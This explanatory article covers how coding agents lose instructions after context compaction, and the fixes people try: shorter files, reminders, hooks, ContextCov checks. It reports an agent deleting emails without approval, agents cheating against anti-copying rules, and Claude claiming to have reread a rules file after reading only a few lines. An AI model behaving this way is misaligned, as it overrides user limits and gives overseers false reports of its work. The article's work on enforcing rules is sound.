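After compaction, a rule may no longer be in the agent's context. Claude Code compacts the conversation when the context approaches its limit, or earlier if the user runs `/compact`. It then rereads the top-level CLAUDE.md and restores up to five files the agent has read or edited, starting with the most recently modified. According to Anthropic, it restores only the path of a file longer than 5,000 tokens.

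What happens to a rule depends on where the user put it. *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* (2025) lists what the documentation promises for each type of file. Suppose the shop project from the first section has a few more rules:

| Rule | Where it is | After compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Use pnpm, never npm | CLAUDE.md in the top folder | Claude Code reloads it from disk at once |
| Never round prices before the final total | CLAUDE.md in src/payments | It returns when the agent next opens a file in that folder |
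| Return all dates in UTC | Path-scoped rule for src/api | It returns when the agent next opens a matching file |
| Leave the billing tests alone | A chat message | It remains only if the summary includes it |

The subfolder file and the path-scoped rule enter the conversation during the work, so compaction summarizes them along with everything else. This usually does little harm, because an agent that returns to editing payment code has to open a file there, which reloads the rule. But by Anthropic's description, only reading, writing or editing a file triggers the reload. A shell command that deletes or moves a whole folder might not, so a rule against such a command could be missing when the agent is about to run it.

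If the agent runs npm after compaction, the summary is not the cause, because the pnpm rule has been reloaded in its original words. The rule should even be easier to follow, since compaction has removed most of the text that competed with it. But in the thread about version 3.0, Cursor's staff said a model can follow rules less well once a summary has replaced the chat. None of the experiments described here measures compliance with a reloaded CLAUDE.md before and after compaction, so it is unclear whether compaction makes its rules easier or harder to follow.

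Other agents handle compaction differently. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and identifies seven compaction strategies, so a rule that survives in one agent may be lost in another. The study leaves out Claude Code and Cursor because their code isn't public.

### How often summaries lose an instruction

Two 2026 studies measured how much summaries leave out. Both concern instructions given in the conversation, so their figures do not apply to a CLAUDE.md that the harness reloads.

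Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real Claude Code sessions that included compaction. A language model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before compaction and that still applied, then judged whether the next summary preserved each one. The summaries preserved about 81% of them. They lost 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions on how to work, such as "pause for review between phases", and 36.8% of the limits on what the agent could touch. A judge from another model family put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19%, so the exact figures depend somewhat on the judge.

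Salle and colleagues think that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. It can continue without a rule about how to work, though it may not do so correctly. An agent can also recover a forgotten feature from the code it has already written, but that code doesn't record a request to leave the billing tests alone. The user in the January Cursor thread cared about a similar rule, that the agent should explain its plan and wait for approval. Such a rule would be among the most likely to disappear if it were given in a chat message.

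The same team ran a controlled experiment with OpenCode. Agents had to rebuild a command-line program from scratch under three rules against cheating: no copying of the original, no internet access, and no implementation derived from the original. The rules appeared only in the first message. The prompt for the summary included an explicit request for constraints that should persist, yet on average the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and the tenth left out about two. Each summary builds on the one before, so a rule left out of one summary can't be recovered in later ones.

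The number of rules lost in a summary depended heavily on which model wrote it. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.3-Codex also compacted most often, 28 times per run compared with 5 for Opus. Part of the rise in losses over a run may therefore be because GPT-5.3-Codex, which left out the most rules, wrote a larger share of the later summaries.

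Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found much heavier losses. They inserted a constraint into the first user message of a history of about 100,000 tokens, compacted the history, and checked whether the constraint remained. The methods they tested kept only 17% of constraints on average. In a separate set of 126 constraints from GitHub issues for real coding tasks, no method kept more than 28.6%.

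The gap between 17% and 81% probably has several causes. Wang and colleagues mostly used small or open-weight models to write the summaries, and two of their methods did not use a language model to summarize and kept almost nothing. They also built many of the histories by joining separate conversations, so a constraint from the first message could look irrelevant by the end. The real sessions used Claude Code, and their 81% is close to the 83% of rules that Opus 4.6 kept in the OpenCode experiment. For someone using Claude Code, 81% is the better guide. In both studies, instructions about process were the most at risk, and every method in Wang and colleagues' experiment kept them least often.

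### Whether the agent then breaks the rule

Losing an instruction does harm only if it changes what the agent does. Wang and colleagues tested this with an agent that was asked to suggest emails for deletion and told "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the sessions when it received a short message such as "continue". In 28 of those 30, the instruction was missing from the summary. *Governance Decay* (2026) reports a similar rise in violations of safety policies, from none with the policy in context to 30% after one compaction.

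Even when the user repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent deleted emails in 13 of the 100 sessions. The summary could misstate the task as deleting promotional emails and spam, when the user had asked only for suggestions. A summary can therefore make an agent more likely to break a rule even when the rule is in its context. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, and stronger models may be less easily misled.

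It is unclear how often this happens in real coding sessions, because Salle and colleagues measured what the summaries lost but not how that affected the outcome. In the OpenCode experiment, the agents that cheated had started cheating before the first compaction, when all three rules were still in their context.

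## Which workarounds help?

If a rule is missing from the context, the user can put it in a file that the harness reloads. Most workarounds are for the harder case, where the rule is in the context but the agent doesn't follow it. Some change the text the agent reads by shortening it, repeating the rule or starting a new session, and others check what the agent does.

### Shorter files

Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) bases the 200-line target on a concern about shared projects, where every team adds its own instructions, nobody deletes any, and the extra lines make agents less likely to follow the ones that matter. It gives no measurements. Kyle at HumanLayer recommends fewer than 300 lines and reports that the company's own file has fewer than 60. Kyle's reason is that the best reasoning models can supposedly follow about 150 to 200 instructions with reasonable consistency, and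 Claude Code's system prompt already used about 50 of those in 2025.

Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* traces the figure of 150 to 200 instructions to Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* They asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 given words, each counted as one instruction. With 500 words, the best models included 68%. According to the summary by Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, models favoured early instructions over late ones most strongly at 150 to 200 instructions, so that range may not be a limit. Some reasoning models were almost flawless up to a threshold and then declined quickly, while Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily.

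The figure is also out of date. Arize, which sells monitoring software, repeated the test in May 2026 and got similar results from three of the original models. But newer models included all 500 words, so Arize made the list longer. GPT-5.5 still included 99% of 5,000 words, while DeepSeek V4 Pro began dropping some at around 750. The test is easier than following project rules, though, because each word has to appear only once, anywhere in the report, while a rule like "Use pnpm, never npm" applies every time the agent installs something.

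Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, used a wider mix of rules, including forbidden words and paragraph counts, and got a result that looks much worse. By 80 rules, none of five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, produced a single answer that obeyed all of them. It made no difference whether the rules were in the system prompt or the user's message, or how Eliav formatted them. But this is a harsh measure. If a model follows each of 80 rules 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect answer is

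$$0.95^{80} \approx 0.017$$

so a model can score close to zero while following nearly every rule.

Most projects probably have well under 80 rules, since the median set of instructions in Zarzycki's census had 818 words and only about half the statements were rules. Together with McMillan's finding that length made no difference between 25 and 500 lines, this suggests that shortening an ordinary file won't improve compliance much. Outdated rules are still worth deleting, because the agent may follow them. Claude Code's `/doctor prompt-audit` command looks for outdated rules and for contradictions between files.

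### Loading rules when they apply

A path-scoped rule keeps the main file short and enters the context close to the work it governs, perhaps two hours into the session. That timing could help, since Canaverde and colleagues found that models still follow a newly given rule late in a conversation. But nobody seems to have measured the effect of timing for path-scoped rules. McMillan's sessions with extra files in subfolders don't test it, because the rule being measured stayed in the top-level file throughout.

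The drawback is that the rule is more often missing, for instance just after compaction, and a very long file may load only in part. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), recent versions with a 200,000-token window load only the start of a scoped file longer than 40,000 characters, with an instruction for Claude to read the rest.

In *Getting Claude to Actually Read Your CLAUDE.md*, Dex (2026) proposes keeping the rules in the main file but marking when each section applies. Testing rules, for example, go inside a tag such as `<important if="you are writing or modifying tests">`. Dex guesses that this helps because Claude no longer has to judge which rules are relevant, and reports "noticeably better adherence" but gives no figures. A condition as broad as "you are writing code" would defeat the purpose because it nearly always holds.

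### Repeating the rules

Gamage writes in the abstract that repeating the rules restores compliance, but none of the trials tested this. Gamage recommends repeating them at least every 7 turns for Qwen and every 10 for Mistral, based on how quickly each model's compliance declined. Compliance with the bullet-point rule had fallen to 50% by roughly those turns, so a user on this schedule would see the rule broken about half the time by the time each reminder was due. In the trials with 20 extra tool descriptions, Qwen's compliance was only 10% at turn 5, before the first reminder would be due.

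Ordinary conversations provide better evidence. Kutomanov's review describes a 2024 experiment in which three models answered questions about images over as many as 20 turns, while the user added up to six lasting requirements. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share that the models met by 22.3 percentage points on average. Some of that gain came from collecting requirements scattered through the conversation, which a CLAUDE.md already does. In a 2026 study by Mittal, also in the review, models lost track of formatting rules as the rules accumulated, and repeating the instruction at the end often brought compliance back to 90–100%.

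Users can repeat rules by hand or have a hook do it. In *Claude’s malicious compliance and normalization of deviance*, a programmer describes using a hook to tell Claude periodically to reread a file of coding rules. Claude had to open the file before doing anything else and then write "I reread CLAUDE2.md". When the hook fired twice in a row, Claude read the whole file the first time but only part of it the second. From then on, it limited how many lines it read. Over seven rereads it read 30, 30, 15, 12, 5, 10 and 10 lines, but still reported having reread the file each time.

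The post replaces the real coding rules with an imaginary one about peanuts in recipes, so it is unclear what harm the partial reading did. An earlier full copy of the rules may also still have been in the context. The programmer now tells Claude to read the rules in full, explains what the rereading is for, and has Claude grade its own compliance. It would be simpler for the hook to print the rules into the context, so that Claude doesn't have to open the file.

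Claude may not follow an instruction even when a hook adds it to every prompt. In *How to Make Claude Code Follow Hook Instructions*, Spence describes a hook that told Claude to go through its available skills (packaged instructions for particular tasks) and load the relevant ones before starting work. In Spence's own tests, the hook had raised the rate at which Claude loaded skills from about 50% to 84–100%. It worked for months, until Claude began skipping the instruction in March 2026. Repeating the instruction in CLAUDE.md helped, but Claude still skipped it occasionally. Other users reported worse performance from Claude that same week, so the cause may have been a change in the model or the service.

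Reminders also take up space in the context window. An 818-word file is about 1,100 tokens, so adding it to each of 30 prompts would use 33,000 tokens, a sixth of a 200,000-token window. It makes more sense to repeat only the two or three rules that the agent keeps breaking.

### Starting again

A user can also end the session, or run `/clear`, and begin the next task with an empty conversation and a newly loaded instruction file. This removes everything in the conversation that could weaken a rule, including earlier replies that broke it and summaries that misstate the task. It also removes anything the user said only in chat, so rules that should last need to be saved in a file first.

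The evidence for restarting sessions is indirect. Models do worse on long inputs, and McMillan's agents followed their rule less often as they wrote more functions, but none of these studies compares restarting with continuing. A restart also can't raise compliance above its level in a new session, and McMillan's agents often broke their rule even then. Gamage suggests a limit of about 15,000 tokens per session for Mistral. That would be hard to keep to in coding, because reading a few large files can use that many.

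A subagent handles part of the work in a fresh context window without ending the main session. The main agent hands over a task, such as searching the logs for an error, and gets back only the subagent's final message. The files the subagent read and the commands it ran don't take up space in the main conversation. But according to Anthropic's documentation, some subagents start without the project's instructions. If a rule matters for such a subagent's task, the user should write it into the subagent's definition, which becomes its system prompt.

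### Blocking the action

All of the workarounds so far still depend on the model following text. A hook that runs before a tool call doesn't. Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to add a date library to the shop project, and the model generates a call to its shell tool with the command `npm install dayjs`. At this point nothing has run. The harness finds a hook registered for this moment, which Claude Code calls PreToolUse, and passes the proposed call to a script such as this one:

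```bash
#!/bin/bash
cmd=$(jq -r '.tool_input.command')
if echo "$cmd" | grep -Eq '(^|[;&|[:space:]])npm([[:space:]]|$)'; then
  echo "This project uses pnpm. Use the pnpm command instead." >&2
  exit 2
fi
exit 0
```

The script extracts the command and looks for npm as a separate word, so `pnpm` doesn't match. Here it finds npm, writes an error message and exits with code 2. The harness treats that code as a refusal, doesn't run the command, and adds the error message to the context. The message restates the rule at the end of the model's input, so the model will usually try `pnpm add dayjs` next. The check works the same way however long the session has run.

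Because the script only matches a pattern, it would wrongly block `grep npm README.md` and miss an npm command inside another script that the agent runs. Claude Code also offers hooks in which a model makes the decision, but these bring back some of the uncertainty. Still, Anthropic prefers hooks or permission settings to a written prohibition, which Claude can fail to follow "in a long session or an ambiguous situation". In Dhuri's tests, a filter outside the agents blocked every forbidden request that reached it, whereas the rules file acted only as advice.

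Linters are programs that check code against style rules after the agent has written it. Kyle recommends them over style rules in CLAUDE.md because they are faster and cheaper than a model, and suggests a hook that runs one whenever the agent finishes and returns the errors for it to fix. Teams can also run checks on the server before merging code. Such a check could catch the npm mistake by finding the package-lock.json file that npm creates, but by then the agent may have built on the wrong installation. Checks that run after the agent has acted also can't undo a command that deleted a database.

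### ContextCov

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) tested a system that uses language models to turn an instruction file into checks of this kind. For the instruction "Use pnpm", the system puts a small program named npm where the shell will find it before the real one. When the agent runs npm, this program blocks the command and tells the agent which rule it broke. It can also catch npm commands inside other scripts. Other checks examine the code or the imports between modules.

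Sharma ran the coding agent OpenCode with GPT-5.2 three ways on each of 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In the first, the agent had only the rules in AGENTS.md. In the second, Claude Opus 4.5 also reviewed the agent's changes against the file, and in the third, ContextCov checked them. Both kinds of feedback could run for up to five rounds.

| Feedback to the agent | Final changes with no violations (%) | Bugs fixed (%) |
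|---|---|---|
| None, rules in AGENTS.md only | 67.0 | 53.0 |
| Review by another model | 50.3 | 52.3 |
| ContextCov's checks | 88.3 | 57.3 |

The violations that remained with ContextCov were all in the code itself, not in commands or the project's structure. The checks didn't stop the agent from fixing bugs. The reviewing model's poor result is a reason to be cautious about having one agent check another, although newer models may do better.

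The 88.3% is somewhat inflated, because Sharma graded the final changes with the same checks that had given the agent its feedback. When people examined 384 of the violations that the checks had found in existing code, about 83% were real, so an agent will sometimes "fix" code that broke no rule. The projects also had no instruction files, so a language model wrote them from contributor guides and linter settings, which contain many rules that a script can check. And since Sharma didn't vary session length, the result shows that checks raise compliance overall, but not that they prevent it from declining as a session gets longer.

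### Rules that a script cannot check

Some rules require judgement to check. Sharma gives an example from the instruction file for Visual Studio Code, which forbids using one component's storage keys just to make changes to that component. A script can't reliably tell which component a key belongs to or why the code uses it, so ContextCov uses a language model to check the rule and only issues a warning. Of its 788 checks, 93 worked this way. The share is probably higher in files that developers write themselves, with rules such as "keep functions readable" or "ask if the request is unclear".

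A hook can often check part of a rule about process. For the user in the January Cursor thread, a hook could block every edit until the user had approved a plan, but it couldn't check whether the plan explained anything. Limits on what the agent may touch are much easier to enforce. For "Leave the billing tests alone", a hook can block edits to the folder that contains those tests. This is worth setting up because summaries often omit such instructions.

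### The special name

Some users add a rule that the agent must address them by an odd name, such as "Mr Tinkleberry". When the name disappears from the replies, they take it as a sign that the agent has stopped following the file, and start a new session.

But a model can keep meeting a requirement, such as using a name, while it breaks a prohibition. In Gamage's trials, Mistral kept including the incident number while it increasingly broke the ban on bullet points. An agent could likewise keep writing "Mr Tinkleberry" while it edits the billing tests. It may also be copying the name from its own earlier replies. The sentence "I reread CLAUDE2.md" was a similarly unreliable signal, because Claude kept writing it after reading only ten lines.

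False alarms are also possible. Qwen often left out the required audit mark while obeying most of the prohibitions. In Mittal's study, giving models a harder task alongside the formatting rules hardly affected compliance with prohibitions, but compliance with requirements about the end of an answer fell by up to 50%. So the agent may stop using the name before or after it stops following the rules the user cares about, depending on the model and the work. The name is more useful at the start of a session, when it shows that the file has loaded, although `/context` shows this more directly.

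### Anthropic's advice for newer models

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that cutting over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its Claude 5 models had caused no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. It now advises users to write fewer rules and rely more on the model's judgement. In its own prompt, for instance, it replaced an instruction to write no comments by default, and never more than one short line, with an instruction to match the surrounding code in comments, naming and style. Earlier models had sometimes needed instructions on how to use tools to be repeated, but Anthropic now gives each one only in the tool's description.

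The result shows that these models can write equally good code without most of Anthropic's own instructions. Many of those instructions described what a competent programmer would do anyway, so a capable model loses little without them. But a model often can't guess a user's rules. Claude can't tell from the code that it should leave the billing tests alone, and a team that is replacing its testing library needs the agent not to match the surrounding code. Anthropic published no figures on whether Claude 5 models follow such rules more reliably, or for longer, than earlier models did.

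The advice on repetition also may not apply to reminders late in a session. Anthropic removed duplicates from the system prompt and the tool descriptions, which the model receives at the start, and didn't report testing whether a reminder helps after three hours of work. A shorter system prompt could still improve compliance with a project's rules, because it leaves fewer instructions that might conflict with them.
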